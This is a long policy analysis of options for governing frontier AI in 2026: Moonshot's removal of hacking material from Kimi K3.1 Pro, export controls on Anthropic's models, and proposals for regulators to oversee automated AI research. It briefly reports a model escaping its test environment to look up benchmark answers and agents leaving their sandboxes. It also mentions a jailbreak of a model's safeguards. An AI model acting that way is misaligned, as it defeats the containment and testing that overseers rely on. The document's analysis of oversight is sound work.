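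The model also has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even a heavily compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. A small-time criminal probably couldn't run K3.1 Pro at home, but a company, a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang could rent servers to run it.

### The removal of hacking material

Moonshot noticed during development that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the company's response. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

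The company then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run the attacker's code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
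| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and a model that solves four out of five such tasks is still good at hacking. Much of this skill seems to come from programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

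Moonshot said it only wanted to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By the company's own figures, the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. An attacker could still use DeepSeek's model instead, so the practical benefit may be small.

No foreign buyer appears to have required this. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking, and neither Maier's account nor Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) mentions a Chinese rule behind it. Chinese officials could have pressed the company privately, but on the public evidence Moonshot acted voluntarily, so it could decide differently about its next model.

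### Why a purchase condition would not work

The US government cannot easily apply a purchase condition to a model like K3.1 Pro, both because it is trying to stop buying Chinese AI and because Moonshot has already given the model away.

Several restrictions on buying Chinese AI are in place. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. GSA's March 2026 draft clause went further and would have banned all foreign AI, including open-source components, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that in June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize the use of" models under American control.

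Governments have sensible reasons for such bans, including the risk that a model contains a hidden flaw or sends data to a foreign government. But a government that refuses to buy from a developer cannot set safety terms in a contract. A ban based on nationality also gives the developer no reason to become safer, because Moonshot would still be banned if it isolated every test and removed all hacking material. A ban that ended once a developer met certain safety standards would provide an incentive, though Washington seems unlikely to offer Moonshot those terms. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips.

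The second problem would remain even if Moonshot became a federal supplier. If it agreed in 2027 to make its models refuse all help with hacking, it could change its own online service and its next model. But the copies people downloaded in November would stay as they were because, as Constantin points out, a developer cannot recall an open model.

People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimate that removing them from the newest model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Doing the same to K3.1 Pro may cost more because of its size, but the cost would still be trivial for a government.

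Moonshot's removal of training data is harder to undo than a refusal, because every copy of the model lacks the removed knowledge. Someone could restore at least part of it by training the model on hacking material, but that takes more skill and money than turning off a filter. A developer has to take measures like this before publishing the weights, so a condition requiring them would also have to bind the developer by then.

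### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government can test a Chinese model without buying it. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights.

The institutes found that K3 was well behind the best American models. K3 failed to use any of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser to run its own code, while the leading models succeeded with about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

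K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards. Doing so made the comparison of abilities fairer, but it also means an ordinary user could have got more hacking help from K3 than the gap in skill suggests.

The findings are already out of date for Chinese models. Three months later, K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's own test. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The House chairs conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity.

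CAISI's results had no direct consequences for Moonshot, which did not need the government's approval to publish K3's weights. A bad result could warn American companies and help them prepare, but neither institute could have delayed the release.

### American companies that use Chinese models

The House committees began their investigation in April 2026 and published the report on November 20. They used three companies as examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

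Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial deal with a Chinese developer or had paid one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A rule could interrupt sales of the Chinese telecommunications equipment that Section 889 covers, because a company had to buy a Huawei router from someone, but a company that downloads Qwen may have no supplier and so no sale to interrupt.

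The chairs nonetheless compare the two cases at length. American carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to remove because a developer can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A model inside a customer service tool is also harder for the government to find than a router because there is little to see.

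The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The chairs' call for a ban suggests that no government-wide rule yet bars federal contractors from using these models.

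The bill of materials looks like the most useful of these ideas for contracts, because a contractor can't keep a promise about a model it doesn't know it is using. But the bill would depend on every company in the chain honestly reporting where its model came from, and a renamed copy of a model could defeat it.

The committees also asked whether American companies have a good alternative. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the choice they want to avoid, between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairs accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from American models, and of selling below cost with state support. The chairs also want a program to build American open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill Congress advanced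 in September would promote such models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

These proposals are mostly about dependence on China. If American companies switched from K3.1 Pro to Ergo, they would depend less on Beijing, but hackers could download either one.

### What a contract can still cover

A federal contract can govern an American company that uses Moonshot's model in federal work, even though it can't govern Moonshot itself. GSA's final clause does this to some extent, since it covers language models that handle government data, no matter who developed them. How much it covers depends on how the contractor runs the model.

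| How a contractor uses K3.1 Pro | Who the GSA clause would probably bind |
|---|---|
| In a chatbot for an agency, on the contractor's own servers | The contractor |
| In the same chatbot, on a cloud company's servers | The contractor and the cloud company |
| In the same chatbot, through Moonshot's online service | The contractor, which would have to pass terms on to Moonshot |
| For its own staff's notes and code | Nobody, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |

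In the first two cases, Moonshot supplies no service and sees no government data, so it is not a subcontractor. In the third, it would receive an agency's prompts. Moonshot would face contract terms only in this third case, which is also the one a security-conscious agency would be quickest to forbid.

The largest gap is the last case, in which a contractor's programmers could write an agency's software with a coding tool that runs on a Chinese model. The clause would usually not apply because the government never receives the tool. The House chairs' ban on Chinese models in federal contract work could cover that use if lawmakers wrote it broadly enough.

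#### The exemption for open components

GSA's final clause includes terms on a model's origin, ownership and foreign control. Will reports that contractors do not have to pass those terms down for some open models and components. The exemption followed complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others about the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). ACT (2026), a technology trade group, had asked GSA to leave out open-weight developers that host no service.

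*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the two parts of the exemption. A "Fully Open Model" is one whose design, weights, code and training data are all public. An "Open-LLM Component" is free, open-source software that anyone may use, change and pass on. The exemption does not cover an "Open-Weight Model", whose developer publishes the weights but not the training code and data.

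K3.1 Pro appears to belong in that last group, because Moonshot has released no information about its training data. It probably isn't an open component either, because Moonshot publishes it under its own license. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the K3 license required companies that host the model as a service and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement. If K3.1 Pro's license has a similar term, not everyone can use the model freely.

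The distinction makes sense for security, because an agency's experts can look for deliberate tampering in public training data and code, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. A fully open model can be just as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro and would be easier to modify, yet the clause would require less of the companies that supply it.

K3's licensing term shows one place where a condition could have more effect. Large American hosting companies need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3, and some of them also want federal business. As a company-wide condition of their federal contracts, the government could require those companies to monitor all customers of powerful open models for hacking or to refuse to host models that fail a CAISI test. This could make casual misuse harder in the United States, but it would not stop anyone from running the weights on their own servers or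 renting them abroad.

### Frontier laws and a foreign developer

None of the three state laws exempts foreign developers, and all three count publishing weights as deployment. So on paper, California's law could have required a transparency report from Moonshot for K3.1 Pro, if the model is large enough to be covered.

K3.1 Pro, the world's leading open-weight model, is quite possibly outside all three state laws, whose threshold is 10^26 training operations. Moonshot does not disclose how much computing it used, but a common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, or fragment of text, in the training data. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so its training would need about 160 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. Developers have more often reported using tens of trillions. Moonshot's heavy use of reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount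 of computing, so the total could still be over the threshold. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and K3.1 Pro probably exceeds it.

Enforcement would be difficult in either place. A state attorney general could sue Moonshot for $1 million, but might struggle to collect it from a company in Beijing. The EU can threaten access to a market that Moonshot may care about more, and its AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a model. Moonshot could obey by closing its European service and taking down its own copy of the weights, but everyone who had already downloaded them would keep them.

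American companies that modify a foreign model are easier to regulate. California counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning toward its threshold. An American company that customized a large enough Chinese model could arguably become a frontier developer, with duties to report incidents and, if its revenue were high enough, to publish a safety framework. Nobody seems to have tested this reading. It would produce odd results for a company like Airbnb, which has high revenue but uses AI to answer questions about bookings.

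### China's own rules

China regulates AI companies extensively and could require Moonshot to take safety measures. Its main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and keep out banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms.

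These rules would cover Moonshot's chatbot in China, but they focus on what the chatbot tells the public. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering a service to the Chinese public, so they leave out much the same training and internal use as American purchase conditions. China's Cybersecurity Law bans supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, which doesn't really describe a general-purpose model. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control but is voluntary. None of these rules seems to have required Moonshot to remove hacking material from K3.1 Pro.

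Chinese policy also encourages developers to publish weights. The House report cites a directive from China's State Council, its cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But the chairs also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing restricted access to protect a commercial or military advantage, it might keep the next Kimi model off the internet, which no condition on a US government purchase could do.

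### The talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China could apply to training in both countries. After a September 2026 summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

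Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, much as OpenAI's agents had gone outside theirs in July. If a Chinese model broke into an American company, or an American model into a Chinese one, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident, not a military operation. But officials can only pass on what they know, and California's experience with OpenAI suggests that they may know very little unless developers have to tell them.

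Nothing the two sides have announced limits what a developer may train or publish. A commitment to human control could eventually lead to rules on testing or open weights, but each government would have to impose them on its own companies.

### How open models help defenders

Open weights also benefit security. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate its breach after filters on commercial models blocked the work. The model would examine attack code, and Hugging Face did not have to send sensitive records to another company. Both advantages come from features that also make open models hard to control.

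Maier reports that Moonshot makes a broader version of this argument. The company says open access helps, for example, teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and it thinks hacking ability should spread gradually. A hospital or small software company without access to a restricted model like Mythos Preview may have to rely on open models to find its own security flaws before an attacker does.

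The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, sees benefits from open-weight models across industries, including lower costs, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

Attackers also get these benefits. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Defenders can fix a flaw once for all their customers, but many organizations install fixes slowly, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't installed them. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how long defenders have a new capability before everyone gets it. By Raschka's measure, they had 64 days between the first closed model at K3.1 Pro's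 level and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights.

Moonshot's data removal does not resolve this, since a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at helping defenders confirm which flaws are serious. Restrictions on Chinese AI also hinder defenders. If Congress barred Chinese models from all federal contract work, a contractor investigating an attack on an agency might have to use Ergo or persuade an American developer to lift its filters, while the attacker could keep using whichever model worked best.

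## Government powers that need no contract

The US government can act on an AI developer without buying anything from it. In 2023 President Biden used a Cold War production law to demand reports on large training runs, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Neither law was written for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have each proposed an AI law that would let the government stop a training run.

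### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Its best-known powers concern production, such as making a factory fill military orders first. Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, relied on a lesser-known power to demand information from companies. The Commerce Department had long used that power to survey industries that supply the military.

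The order applied to any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A covered company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from theft and tampering;
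- who held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the act to collect this information. The reports were confidential, so the public doesn't know how many companies filed them or what officials learned. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

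None of these duties depended on a sale or a release. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, would have had to report a training run above the threshold while still planning it. The order was weaker on internal deployment, because a company did not have to describe how its own staff used a model. It also required no particular safety measures, so a company that truthfully reported poor security was still in compliance.

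To learn about foreign developers, Biden's order called for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models. Commerce proposed that rule too, under separate emergency powers, but never finalized it. The Center for American Progress considers Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies small compared with what the Trump administration has since assembled.

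The reporting power probably remains usable. Revoking the 2023 order did not change the act, so a president could issue a similar order while the relevant part of the act is in force. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Some Republicans in Congress called the 2023 order an overreach, and a developer could argue that a power to survey defense suppliers does not extend to continuous oversight of commercial research. The government's reply would be stronger now than in 2023, because the military uses frontier models and officials treat their hacking ability as a security problem. The penalty for willfully refusing to report is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, though its executives might take the prison term more seriously.

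### The June 2026 export-control order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or transfer either one to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

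Export lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce uses it to notify one company privately that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In this case, it lifted the requirement on June 30 after a security review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models returned on July 1.

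*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter cited concerns that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyberweapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

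If Sacks is right, the government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Attackers could have used the jailbreak within hours, and Congress had not given officials a power designed for such cases. But the government published neither its evidence nor the letter, so outsiders could not tell which account was more accurate.

#### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, although the letter restricted all foreign nationals. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

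Both grounds require an export, and it is unclear whether Claude answering a user's question counts as one. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the user never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it has said that the mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release.

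Commerce could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this response is weak because the rules already exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

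Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible. He suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. That theory would support a limit on certain answers more easily than a ban on all foreign access. He also notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. The House evidently doubted that the law already did so. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, apparently before any judge ruled on them.

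#### What continued inside Anthropic

Export law fits a model's weights much better than it fits a chat with the model. A foreign researcher who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself. The order therefore had its firmest legal basis where it applied inside the company.

Even there, it restricted people by nationality. US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully keep using both models for Anthropic's research, and the published accounts of the letter describe no ban on the company training new ones. No public account establishes whether internal use continued. Rozenshtein warns that excluding foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

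Commerce could presumably send a similar letter about an unreleased model, or to a developer with no customers, because a release to a foreign employee requires no sale. Such a letter could severely restrict a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but a developer with enough American staff could keep running a dangerous model as before.

The US government can use export controls to deny foreign developers American models and chips, but not to order Moonshot to stop a training run in Beijing. The controls also lose most of their effect once a developer publishes a model's weights, though Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. American open-weight models pose a further legal problem because the export rules exempt widely distributed software. Thorlin (2026), in *The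 Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that past rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models.

### Licensing without published criteria

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. By then the policy group FAI had already concluded in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June executive order on voluntary testing had in effect established an involuntary licensing system, a conclusion many critics shared.

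Licensing is common for dangerous products, and much of the criticism of the approval system concerns its lack of rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic or what the company had to do to satisfy it. A developer in that position cannot tell in advance whether its next model will pass. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, describing the system as "opaque, almost vibes-based." In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

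Unpublished rules also make favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, with early access to a new model before an election, but excludes the Democratic National Committee. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the present system voters might never learn of it if it did.

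The government has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, because publishing it would help attackers. That does not justify hiding the criteria for approval, which would tell an attacker much less. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to write that power into law and give companies access to the courts.

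### ARI's August blueprint

ARI's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover a developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Revenue would not matter, so Safe Superintelligence would be exempt only if its training fell below either threshold. Because ARI defines deployment to include internal use, the duties would apply even to a research model that no customer sees.

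Each developer would publish a safety framework, as the state laws already require, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for it. The framework would have to cover five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- hacking;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns;
- loss of control.

It would also have to state when the developer would stop developing or using a model. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their commitments in the past two years.

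Government examiners would test models and inspect the companies. ARI bases this on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Accredited private firms could later take over some checks on whether a company follows its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was good enough. This would fill the largest gap in Illinois's audits, which a company can pass by following a weak framework.

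#### Reports on automated research

The blueprint's quarterly reports address the problem of AI research outpacing the people who oversee it. A developer would report how much of its computing power went to autonomous research and what share of the results a person had examined. It would also have to assess whether reviewers had enough time and information to check the work, and whether they could step in before the work was built into something else. ARI prefers measures that an examiner can audit and would use companies' own estimates of saved labor only as a supplement.

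If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change. ARI took this schedule from securities law, under which public companies file quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. With quarterly reports, officials would have seen part of the 2026 rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research as it happened. A jump within one quarter might have required a separate notice, depending on how the regulator defined a material change, which the blueprint leaves to later rules.

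#### Emergency orders

Named senior officials could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release, or to recall a model already in service. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force, up to a fixed limit, while the court considered the case on an expedited schedule. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

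Under these rules, the government would have had to go to court by the evening of Monday, June 15, to keep its restriction on Anthropic in place. A judge could then have examined the jailbreak in private and heard both sides. Instead, the controls lasted 18 days based on a letter.

The evidence requirement protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it could make the power slow to use against an unreleased model. For example, a court might not have found severe harm imminent in late May 2026, when the first warning signs of the Hugging Face breach appeared. The regulator's ordinary powers might have been more useful then, because ARI would require prompt incident reports and allow examiners to investigate a company after receiving one.

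### Amodei's November plan

In June, days before Commerce sent its letter, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous deployments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, goes further by outlining a law that would regulate models from the start of training, though it rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Under Amodei's plan, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine models for dangers that include biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The plan's most far-reaching term, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), would let the government block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as releases. Amodei wants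 a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily.

The plan would allow a block when a model presents an "unacceptable risk to the public", which is open to wide interpretation. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, was more specific. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach did much less damage than that, so the government would have had to show that the model might do far worse next time.

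#### Evaluators inside the company

Every frontier company would also have to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. An evaluator who sits in meetings and reads internal messages can learn about a model that no formal report mentions. At OpenAI, an evaluator might have heard about the agents' message board in May and asked why the security leaders had not heard about it. But employees also saw the board and did not stop the tests, so an evaluator would need someone outside the company to report concerns to.

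#### A wait before one model helps build the next

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones could not immediately use it to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A fifth principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, but how it would work is less clear.

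The wait could last past a model's release. If a 60-day wait had started when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, the model could not have helped improve its successors until April 25, 2026, more than two weeks after the company announced it. People would have had more time to find its faults before those faults could spread to another model.

Researchers could still use the previous model, much as OpenAI's staff switched to other models when the company restricted Astra in August, so a wait would probably slow automated research by less than 60 to 90 days per model. Regulators would also have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, and many experiments do both.

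The table compares which developers and activities each instrument covers.

| Instrument | Training | Internal deployment | Developers that sell nothing | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Reports above 10^26 operations | Test results and weight security only | Yes | Indirectly, through a proposed rule for US cloud companies |
| June 2026 export controls | Only by restricting foreign staff | Only by restricting foreign staff | Possible, though the order named only Anthropic | Denies them access to US models |
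| ARI's blueprint | Standards, inspections and emergency halts | The same, plus reports on automated research | Yes, above both thresholds | No separate terms |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments and power to block | The same, plus the wait | Yes, if they train frontier models | Limits on chips and remote computing for China |

### Capture, secrecy and cost

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, where a company shapes the rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a related point about Amodei's earlier essay in September, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An industry-wide limit on pace could preserve that lead. Large companies can also afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones.

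The capture argument is weaker against the waiting period, which applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The wait would therefore bind the leading company most often, and a company catching up might rarely have to wait. Capture is also a reason to keep developers from writing the rules rather than a reason to have no rules. Karpf himself favors regulation but objects to trusting Amodei with it. ARI would let developers advise on standards but leave the decision to the regulator, and it would restrict examiners from taking jobs at the companies they examine.

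Sacks prefers to leave safety to the developers, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he describes the fears about AI as "becoming a panic". Amodei answers that self-regulation fails if even one company defects. Anthropic's own conduct gives that view some support. It has delayed training its next model from November to January, but its voluntary wait before using a new model for capability research is only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wildly inadequate. If only one company waited 90 days, it would fear losing ground to its rivals, which is an argument for a common rule.

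Secrecy is a harder problem for ARI than for the June order, which critics usually target, because ARI's blueprint depends on confidential reports. Publishing them in full would show competitors how a company does its research and might show thieves what to steal. ARI would publish summaries of safety and oversight information, along with a combined annual report on all developers. The public would still have to trust the regulator to act on the information it didn't publish. Judicial review of emergency orders would provide some protection against overreach, but it wouldn't help if the regulator did too little.

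The main drawback of these plans would be delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days should shorten the American lead by less than that, because developers could continue their research with older models. But the lead may be small, since the best Chinese open-weight model became available 64 days after a closed model first matched its score. Amodei would also tighten controls on chips, block China's remote access to data centers and crack down on distillation. These measures might slow Chinese developers, but they would not make those developers' models safer.

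The government would also need to hire people who can examine frontier models, and AI companies pay such people very well. ARI concedes that federal examiners probably could not continuously inspect every developer as the industry grows, so it leaves room for private firms. The blueprint would cover only a handful of companies at first, and it would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

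### Federal bills

Congress had not enacted any of this by early December 2026. ARI reported in August that the Senate Commerce Committee was planning to take up frontier AI legislation within weeks, but on November 30 Stanton described federal legislation as largely stalled. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House. Members had also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would widen incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress regards both as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the government's power to restrict models.

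Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said AI will be a top priority for them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a frontier law would need considerable Republican support or a change of mind at the White House.
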